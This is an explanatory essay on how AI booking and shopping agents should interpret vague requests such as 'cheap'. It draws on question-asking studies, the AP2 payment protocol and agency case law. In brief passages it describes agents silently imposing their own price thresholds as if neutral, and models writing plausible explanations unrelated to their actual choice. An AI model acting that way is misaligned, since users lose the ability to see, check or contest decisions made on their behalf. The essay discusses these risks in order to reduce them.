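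Before submitting a first plan, three of the four models learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. The fourth asked almost nothing. This small gap disappeared on the 17 large tasks in the main group. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the twins. Across all tasks, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start. Choosing one of ten hotels is much easier than routing vehicles, and an agent can check directly whether two possible price limits lead to different bookings.

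### A limited number of questions

A designer can limit how many questions the agent may ask instead of calculating the value of each one. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, did this with eight models on shopping and customer-service tasks. They scored each question from one to three for the demand it made on the user's attention. The score was higher if another language model judged the question hard to understand or not worth asking.

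| Maximum number of questions | Reduction in attention cost | Loss of task reward (points out of 100) | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

With these limits, the agents kept 86% to 94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, but they earned much of that reward without asking anything. The last column counts only the reward that asking added, and a limit of one question lost about half of it. Questions beyond the third added less, about 1.8 points of reward per unit of the user's attention. A user who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention would therefore be better off with a limit.

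The number of questions a model asked did not predict how much it gained from asking. In the telecommunications domain, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models that are better at asking should be allowed more questions. When they treated a unit of attention as worth three points of reward, the three models that gained the most per unit of attention, including GPT-6 Astra, did best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five did best with a limit of one.

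They also tried a version of the value-of-information rule, but it did not help. It took slightly more of the user's attention than unlimited questions did (30.7 against 29.5 on a 100-point scale), and the reward was two points lower. This is only weak evidence against Dong and colleagues, because the version estimated how much an answer would reveal about the user's needs, not how much it would improve the decision. An agent could learn a lot about the traveler's price limit from an answer and still book F.

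The shopping task in these tests is closer to the hotel example than Dong and colleagues' version is, because the shopper's hidden requirements included a price cap. A request might say only "Find me milks & creams", so the agent had to ask about package size, dietary requirements and her price cap. The average request left out seven requirements, and agents that could ask as many questions as they liked discovered only 31% of them. But the request contained no word like "cheap", and the simulated shopper could always give an exact cap when asked.

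Asking good questions also isn't enough if the agent loses track of the answers. In *RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), language models played shoppers who could give up and leave. On a scale from 0 to 2, agents scored 1.43 for their clarifying questions in completed sessions and 1.25 in abandoned ones. Their scores for keeping track of what the shopper wanted differed far more, at 0.98 and 0.23. For example, an agent loses track if it suggests hotel G two messages after a traveler has said that 90 euros is her limit.

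### Searching before asking

The answer to a question may already be in the traveler's old bookings or her employer's travel policy. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, studied whether an agent should look for missing information itself or ask for it. Their test with language models is the closest so far to a request for something that arrives "soon".

Each agent had to choose, from four suppliers, the cheapest that could deliver within a time limit the manager had not stated. The agent could search old documents, ask the manager, or do work that didn't depend on the answer, such as calculating each supplier's full price. Four agents shared one manager, who answered at most one question per period. There was a 30% chance that the limit was on record, and if it was, each search had an 80% chance of finding it. The penalties were 1 point per unfinished task for each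 period of delay, 0.1 for sending a question, and 0.5 for answering one. All the agents ran on GPT-6.1 Sol.

Wang and colleagues compared four policies. Agents following "always ask" never searched. Agents following "search once" finished their other work, searched once and asked only if the search failed. The "separate" policy computed the best plan for each agent as if no other agent needed the manager. The researchers' own "coordinated" policy also estimated how much each pair of agents would delay each other by sharing her. The table gives each policy's average total cost over ten sets of four tasks, so lower is better.

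| Manager available | Cost of a search | Coordinated | Separate | Always ask | Search once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every period | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Every period | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of periods | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of periods | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

When the manager was always available, simply asking was nearly as good as anything else, and asking only after a search had failed was much worse. When she was hard to reach, searching was more useful. The last two rows are noisy because the results depended heavily on when she happened to be free. For the last row, however, the coordinated policy also does better in calculations from the underlying model.

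One of the researchers' formulas explains when an agent should keep searching while it waits for an answer. If its other work is finished and the manager is unavailable, another search is worthwhile when

q · (η + w / a) > c

Here q is the chance that the search succeeds, η the cost of answering, w the cost of one period's delay, a the chance that the manager is available in a given period, and c the cost of a search. For a first search, q is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. If the manager is available a quarter of the time, the left side is 0.24 × (0.5 + 1/0.25), or 1.08. An agent on its own should therefore search if a search costs 0.1 but not if it costs 1.5. With four agents, a search costing 1.5 can be worthwhile because a successful search leaves the manager free to answer another agent. In that case, the coordinated policy averaged 3.6 searches per set of tasks, and the separate policy made none.

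An agent with other work to do should often ask sooner than an idle one, because it can send its question, keep working, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. An idle agent loses less by checking the records before it interrupts anyone. Wang and colleagues therefore warn against judging agents by how rarely they ask.

The manager in this test had an exact maximum in mind, whereas a buyer who asks for something "soon" may not. The agents also could not act on a guess, so the test doesn't show when they should have chosen a delivery time themselves. All 640 of their supplier choices were correct, which is further evidence that current models handle a limit well once they know it.

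### How long a question can wait

An agent can ask as soon as it receives a request, or it can look at the options first. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works. They removed information from instructions and then supplied it when the agent was 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through its task. The agent couldn't ask for the information, so the results depended only on when it arrived. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

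| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal (tool-use tasks) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Where to find the data (tool-use tasks) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| A rule or threshold (code-repair tasks) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

An agent that learned its goal late had usually done the wrong work already. Information about a rule or threshold lost its value more slowly and was still useful near the end. This result is the most relevant to "cheap", but it comes from 31 combinations of task and model, all involving software repair. The tool-use tasks provide no useful comparison because agents did equally badly on them with and without the rule.

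The agent doesn't commit the traveler to anything until it pays for a hotel, so it should usually look through the list before asking what she means by "cheap". Until it knows the prices, it can't tell whether F is the right choice under every plausible limit. It should ask earlier if another purchase depends on the answer, for example if the hotel's location determines which airport she should fly to.

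Models rarely time their questions well on their own. Gulati and colleagues also ran 100 sessions per model on seven office tasks in which the agent was free to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. For a purchasing agent, asking at a fixed step just before payment would be more reliable than relying on the model to ask when it needs to.

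Waiting for an answer is also risky, because F may sell out before the traveler reads the message. If E is refundable, the agent can book it at once, ask her, and switch to C or F if she prefers. She then has a room while she decides, so a late answer does little harm.

### A number or a choice of hotels

The agent can ask for a number ("What is the most you would pay?") or offer real hotels ("Would you rather have C or F?"). The table uses the same probabilities and scores as before and assumes that the traveler picks the offered hotel that suits her best and that the agent books it.

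| Question | Expected score | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|
| None (the agent books E) | 7.8 | 0 |
| The most she would pay | 10 | 2.2 |
| C, E or F? | 10 | 2.2 |
| C or F? | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| C or E? | 9.0 | 1.2 |
| E or F? | 8.8 | 1.0 |

The best pair leaves out E, the hotel the agent would have booked by itself. E is a compromise between the other two, so if the agent can offer the traveler only two hotels, it is better to offer one that suits a strict limit and one that suits a generous limit.

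Asking "E or F?" could also lead the agent to book an option it didn't offer. If the traveler picks E, her limit is probably 90 but may be 75. By the agent's calculation, C would then be the better booking, with an expected score of 8.2 against 7.6 for E. But a traveler who chose E and received a confirmation for C would reasonably think the agent had malfunctioned. The agent can avoid this by offering C, E and F.

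Asking the traveler for a price limit works as well as offering her all three hotels only if the limit she gives is right. If she hasn't seen the prices, she may be unable to name a limit or may guess badly. If everyone whose real limit is 90 euros says 80, the agent books C for them, which scores 7 instead of 10, and the value of the question falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Offering the hotels gives her real prices to react to, and her choice also shows how she weighs price against distance, which a price limit doesn't.

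A price limit is more useful than a hotel's name if F sells out, because the agent can use "up to 100 euros" to choose another hotel. A list of hotels can also leave out what she wants. If her limit is 60 euros, none of the three is cheap enough, so the agent should add "or something cheaper" to the list.

Acikgoz and colleagues give an example of an agent that searches first and then offers a choice. It learns that a group wants Italian food, finds three Italian restaurants with a table at 8 p.m., and asks which one to book. The group doesn't have to describe its preferences further, and the agent can book whichever restaurant the group picks.

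Describing two or three hotels takes more words than asking for a number, but this may not bother users much. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare conversations with equal numbers of questions. When the annotators found one conversation more tiring, it was the one whose questions were computed to be less worthwhile in about 74% of cases. The number of words in the questions predicted the annotators' judgments little better than chance.

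An agent can also propose a single hotel and wait for an objection, but people don't always say what is wrong. In a study by Tang and colleagues, 19 people played a user who held the missing facts. When shown a wrong plan, they left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. Tests with simulated users like this can therefore make the method look better than it is. If the traveler answers "too expensive" to a proposal of F, the agent still doesn't know whether E is cheap enough. Asking "Shall I book F at 95 euros, or would you prefer C at 72?" makes a useful reply more likely.

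### When the probabilities are unreliable

The value of a question depends on the probabilities of the possible limits, and these may come from the same language model whose thresholds are unstable. This is a serious objection to the whole method. How serious it is for one booking depends on how much the result changes with the probabilities, which the agent can check by varying them:

| Probability that her limit is 100, 90 or 75 | Best hotel without asking | Value of asking her limit |
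|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | E | 2.2 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | E | 2.0 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | C | 2.3 |
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | C | 1.7 |
| 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | F | 0.7 |

In the first four rows, the probabilities differ widely and the best hotel changes, but the question is always worth between 1.7 and 2.3 points. If her effort in answering counts as a loss of 1 point, the agent should ask in all four cases. So it can be fairly sure it should ask even when it isn't sure which hotel to book.

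The last row is more worrying because an agent that is 90% sure of one limit decides not to ask. If that confidence is misplaced, it books F without checking with a traveler who may have wanted C. Language models tend to be overconfident in this way. Matsnev found that the confidence models reported was higher than their actual success rate for every method and benchmark. The Wavelength game showed that asking one model repeatedly doesn't solve this. The traveler's earlier decisions and surveys of how people use the word are better evidence.

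An agent can sometimes decide without probabilities. Tang and colleagues measure the importance of a missing fact by its regret, the loss that the safest plan could still cause if the agent doesn't know the fact. For the three hotels, the agent takes each hotel's largest shortfall from 10. This is 4 for C, 6 for E and 9 for F, so C is the safest booking, and she would lose at most 4 points by choosing it.

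The question is worth at most 4 points, whatever the probabilities. If answering would inconvenience her by more than 4 points, for example because she is asleep in another time zone, the agent shouldn't ask. With free cancellation, the maximum drops to 2. Even when the possible regret is large, asking may not be worthwhile, because the worst case may be very unlikely.

This method still needs the list of possible limits and the satisfaction scores, which a model may also get wrong. If the model omits a limit of 60 euros, neither calculation includes the possibility that she wanted A. If it overestimates how much she minds paying 5 euros more than planned, the agent may ask about differences she doesn't care about. A designer can check for both mistakes by having the agent ask a sample of travelers even when the calculation favors booking without asking, and recording how often their answers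 would have changed the booking.

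## Reporting the chosen threshold and answering for it

Suppose the agent decides not to ask, books hotel E at 88 euros and writes, "Your cheap hotel near the center is booked." Because the message repeats the traveler's own words, it looks as if there was nothing to decide. She can't tell that hotel F cost 7 euros more and was 400 meters closer, or that the agent ruled it out using a price limit she never saw.

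Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that such silent choices are a distinct problem. Ambiguity collapse happens when a language model settles on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what the term should mean. The definition covers vague words such as "cheap" as well as ambiguous ones. People also settle open terms for one another, but a model does it for many users at once, who tend to accept its fluent answer as final and usually have no procedure for contesting it.

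### What a silent choice can hide

Most of the paper's examples come from law, education and politics, and some of its nine risks hardly apply to shopping. For instance, a vague slogan can hold a political movement together, but "cheap" doesn't serve that purpose in a purchase request.

Like any hard filter, the price limit also hides near misses, so the traveler loses sight of alternatives. She can't tell that F was a borderline case, because after filtering it is just "not cheap". Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "normative smuggling" for replacing the user's reasons with the model's own criteria and presenting the result as neutral. Using "below the median price" as the limit is a decision about how to spend her money, although the phrase sounds like a fact about hotels.

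Whoever designs the agent also gains control over what "cheap" means. A company that earns a commission on each booking could profit from a loose reading of the word. If the agent saves its first guess as her limit, the guess can become permanent. If thousands of agents share one cut-off, hotels can set their prices by it. With a common limit of 91.50 euros, hotel E could raise its price from 88 to 91 euros without losing any of those bookings.

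The paper's arguments are about what could happen, and it leaves the measurement of harm to later work. It cites studies in which models applied different implicit definitions of "hate speech", or made different trade-offs from people in everyday subjective tasks, but none about prices. The shopping agents that treated "around 300 yuan" as a maximum are closer evidence. They show that models apply their own interpretations of vague amounts, but they don't show that buyers were misled or worse off.

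Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful, but they worry that people will deliberate less as a result. Their example is applicants who relied on law school rankings instead of asking what "best" meant to them. That loss seems small when an agent books one night in a hotel, since the traveler may be glad not to think about it, but it would matter more for a wedding venue.

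### What to tell the traveler

A better confirmation for hotel E might read:

> I booked hotel E for 88 euros, 1.1 km from the main square. You didn't give a limit, so I counted rooms as cheap if they were below 91.50 euros, the median price of the ten hotels with a room free that night, and as near if they were within 1.2 km. Hotel F is closer, at 0.7 km, but its price of 95 euros is just over the limit. You can cancel E free of charge until 6 p.m. on Thursday. You can reply "F" to switch, or send me your own limit.

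The words "you didn't give a limit, so I counted" show that the agent chose the threshold. Without them, the traveler might mistake 91.50 euros for an official price category.

If the agent names the comparison class, she can catch a bad one, such as the two expensive hotels left during the trade fair. She would easily spot the mistake if the agent reported "below the median of the two hotels with a room free" rather than "below the typical price".

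The message includes F because it came closest to qualifying. F would qualify if the price limit were 3.50 euros, or about 4%, higher. Hotel C would qualify only if the distance limit rose from 1.2 to 1.9 km, an increase of 58%. C is still worth mentioning if the traveler usually puts price first, since it would save her 16 euros. G isn't worth mentioning, because F is both cheaper and more central.

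In the last two sentences of the message, the agent tells her how to change the choice and how long she has. If she replies with a limit of 100 euros, the agent should apply it to this trip and check with her before using it for other trips.

Not every booking needs this much detail, and travelers who get long messages each time will probably stop reading them. If every plausible limit leads to the same hotel, the agent only needs to report the hotel's name, price and location.

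The explanation also has to be true. A language model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice, and the threshold it states can differ from the one its choices imply. It is safer to have ordinary code fill in the numbers from the filter it applied. If the agent ranked the hotels by a combined score, it applied no limit of 91.50 euros, and the message should describe how it weighed price against distance.

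Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest similar designs, such as showing several interpretations side by side or letting users switch between a best guess and the alternatives. They also describe a content-moderation system that applies several paraphrases of one policy and sends a case to people when the verdicts conflict. A purchasing agent could likewise try "cheap", "inexpensive" and "low-priced", and mention both E and F if the choice of word changes the booking. Agreement among the paraphrases would prove little, though, because models' answers vary less than people's.

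### From "cheap" to a signed limit

Payment systems need an explicit limit before they transfer money. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. AP2 lets shops and payment companies check that a user authorized an agent's purchase. The check uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the agent may buy and how much it may pay.

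In an early version of AP2, a mandate could contain the request in ordinary language. The example in its *A2A extension* is "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size". The mandate names no merchant, product or maximum price, and under one of its settings the user does not have to confirm the cart. An agent could therefore have bought any red shoes in the user's size that it considered cool.

In version 0.2, a user who will be absent when the agent pays signs "open" mandates that contain limits. Deterministic code, not a language model, must check the purchase against those limits. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines two kinds of limit, a list of permitted merchants and a list of acceptable items. Its *Payment Mandate* defines eight more, including an amount range with a required maximum.

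| The user's words | What the standard limits can express | What the agent must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| "cheap" | A maximum amount | The amount |
| "near the center" | A list of acceptable items | Which hotels are near |
| "soon" | A time window for the payment, but not for delivery | Which offers arrive soon enough |

The amount range can also include a minimum, which would suit a request for "around 100 euros" or a traveler who distrusts very low prices. Developers can add new kinds of limit, such as a maximum distance, if they specify exactly how code should check them, but someone would still have to choose a number for "near."

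Even a numeric limit can be misread. The documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. A developer who follows that example and enters 91.50 would set a limit of less than one euro if the checking code expects cents.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats how the agent works out what the user wants as "outside of the scope". The protocol's checks can show that the agent stayed below 91.50 euros, but not that 91.50 euros was a sensible reading of "cheap".

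The main safeguard is confirmation. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires an agent that will buy in the user's absence to "repeat back" what it expects to purchase and get the user's approval, for example with a fingerprint. In one of the documentation's examples, a user asks for two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. The $1,000 fits directly into a mandate, but "close" must become a list of acceptable tickets, possibly before any are on sale. If the request doesn't name a specific product, the merchant can require the user to return and confirm. An "unresolved constraint" error in AP2's *Flow Examples* has the same effect.

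Repeating the price limit back to the traveler helps only if the traveler can judge it. A screen that shows "maximum 91.50 euros" doesn't show that option F costs 95, and AP2 doesn't require the agent to mention options just over the limit.

The signed mandates also serve as evidence in a dispute. They would show that she approved 91.50 euros, but version 0.2 has no standard field for the word "cheap". Code can check the new mandates more reliably than the old ones, but they provide less evidence of whether the agent translated her request well. A designer should therefore keep the original request alongside the limit. Her approval may also matter for liability. According to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an outside summary of the earlier specification, that specification's table of liability cases separated wrong picks the user had approved from those she had not. Version 0.2 leaves the details of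 resolving disputes to others.

Google's agentic checkout avoids most of the problem by having the shopper enter a number. *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) describes the feature as it launched in the US in November 2025. A shopper picks an item, down to the size and color, and enters the amount she wants to spend. Google notifies her when the price falls within that budget. If the merchant is eligible, she can have Google buy the item, which it does only after she confirms the purchase and shipping details.

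Shoppers can still use vague words before checkout. A shopper who asks for "cozy sweaters" sees pictures and chooses for herself. Another feature responds to searches for products "near me" by phoning nearby stores to ask about stock and prices. Google's system picks the stores, so it also determines how far "near" extends. If it picks poorly, the shopper misses some useful information but loses no money.

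### The law on unclear instructions

Long before software agents existed, courts had to decide who bore the loss when a merchant gave an agent an unclear order. The leading English case is *Ireland v. Livingston*, which the House of Lords decided in 1872. Livingston, a merchant in Liverpool, had ordered 500 tons of sugar from a firm in Mauritius at a maximum price. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm could get only about 400 tons at his price and shipped that. Livingston refused it, saying he had ordered a single cargo of roughly 500 tons.

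The Lords ruled for the firm because the order could also be read as allowing several shipments of the sugar. Lord Chelmsford reasoned that if an order has two possible meanings and the agent acts on one in good faith, the principal cannot reject the result because he meant the other.

400 tons was outside even the 50-ton allowance, although the case is often cited for its loose quantity. The dispute was about whether the order meant one shipment or several, which is an ambiguity between two readings, whereas "cheap" has a range of possible limits. The reasoning seems to extend to vague words, as long as the agent's limit is within the range a reasonable person would accept. That range surely includes hotel E at 88 euros but not hotel I at 165.

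The seller can rely on the rule as well. In *Majeed v. Weiss*, a 1921 case from Ceylon, a London merchant telegraphed his agent to get a seller to renew an expired offer. The agent thought he was also supposed to accept the renewed offer, and did. The court held the merchant to the contract and said that both the agent and the seller could insist on the agent's honest interpretation. By the same reasoning, a traveler whose human agent booked E could not refuse to pay the hotel on the grounds that she had meant "under 80 euros".

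In *Kinnear v. Powell*, a New York court observed that a disputed phrase would have shielded the agents from liability if it had appeared in their principal's instructions. This suggests that agents can't rely for protection on ambiguity they introduce themselves, as when a booking app labels one of its own buttons "cheap".

A more important limit comes from the Court of Appeal's *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Indian buyers of cloves from Singapore learned that the ship and cargo were lost. They got an Indian court to forbid Punjab and Sind Bank from paying under its letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. European Asian Bank had already paid the seller a discounted sum and wanted the promised money from Punjab and Sind Bank.

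It won without a full trial because, according to a summary of the judgment, Punjab and Sind Bank had clearly told it that it was entitled to act and would be paid. But Lord Justice Robert Goff also discussed the rule about unclear instructions, saying that anyone relying on their own interpretation must have acted reasonably in doing so. If the ambiguity is obvious from the document and there is time, the agent may have to ask first, especially now that communication is easy.

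Because "cheap" is obviously vague and software can send a question in seconds, Goff's remark, taken literally, would require a question before almost every purchase requested in such terms. That reading is probably too strict, since he made reasonableness depend on all the circumstances, and people often delegate a purchase to avoid answering questions about it. His point applies better to a choice between two distinct readings, such as the old town and the business district. His standard also differs from calculating the value of a question, because a court considers whether the agent behaved reasonably, not whether it made the best choice.

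In the United States, the issue is covered by section 2.02 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the law published by the American Law Institute in 2006. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning counts. Otherwise, the agent must interpret the instructions as a reasonable person in its position would in context, given its duty of loyalty. So an agent that knows its traveler never considers rooms above 80 euros cheap could not defend choosing E by pointing to the median.

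A principal's silence can also count as consent. In *International Paper Co. v. Spicer* (1906), a New York manufacturer required its Sydney agents to submit all contracts for approval. The High Court of Australia held that the clause could reasonably mean that a contract was binding unless the company objected. If the buyers had relied on that reading, a jury could treat the company's failure to object within a reasonable time as consent. A clear report lets a traveler object while she can still cancel, but it may also weaken her position if she reads it and does nothing.

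### When the agent is software

These rules assume an agent that can hold duties and pay damages. Software can do neither, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, allows automated systems to form contracts even if no person reviewed what they did.

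Samir Chopra and Laurence White explain in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that if software is merely a tool, its user is responsible for every contract it makes, including ones she could not have foreseen. They prefer to borrow from agency law, which would limit her responsibility to what she had authorized. A traveler who asked for a cheap room would have to pay for hotel I at 165 euros if the software were a tool, but under agency law she could argue that no reasonable reading of "cheap" included it.

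That argument might still fail against the hotel. Agency law also protects outsiders who reasonably rely on an agent's apparent authority, and the hotel received an ordinary booking, not her request. Her better claim may be against the company that runs the agent. If the company agreed to act for her, it could count as her agent in the legal sense, and a court could ask whether its software interpreted "cheap" reasonably. If it only supplied a tool, she would have to rely on the contract or consumer law.

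A signed limit would help her more than either theory, because outsiders can check it. If the payment mandate set a maximum of 91.50 euros, the payment companies would have to reject a charge of 165 euros before the hotel received any money.
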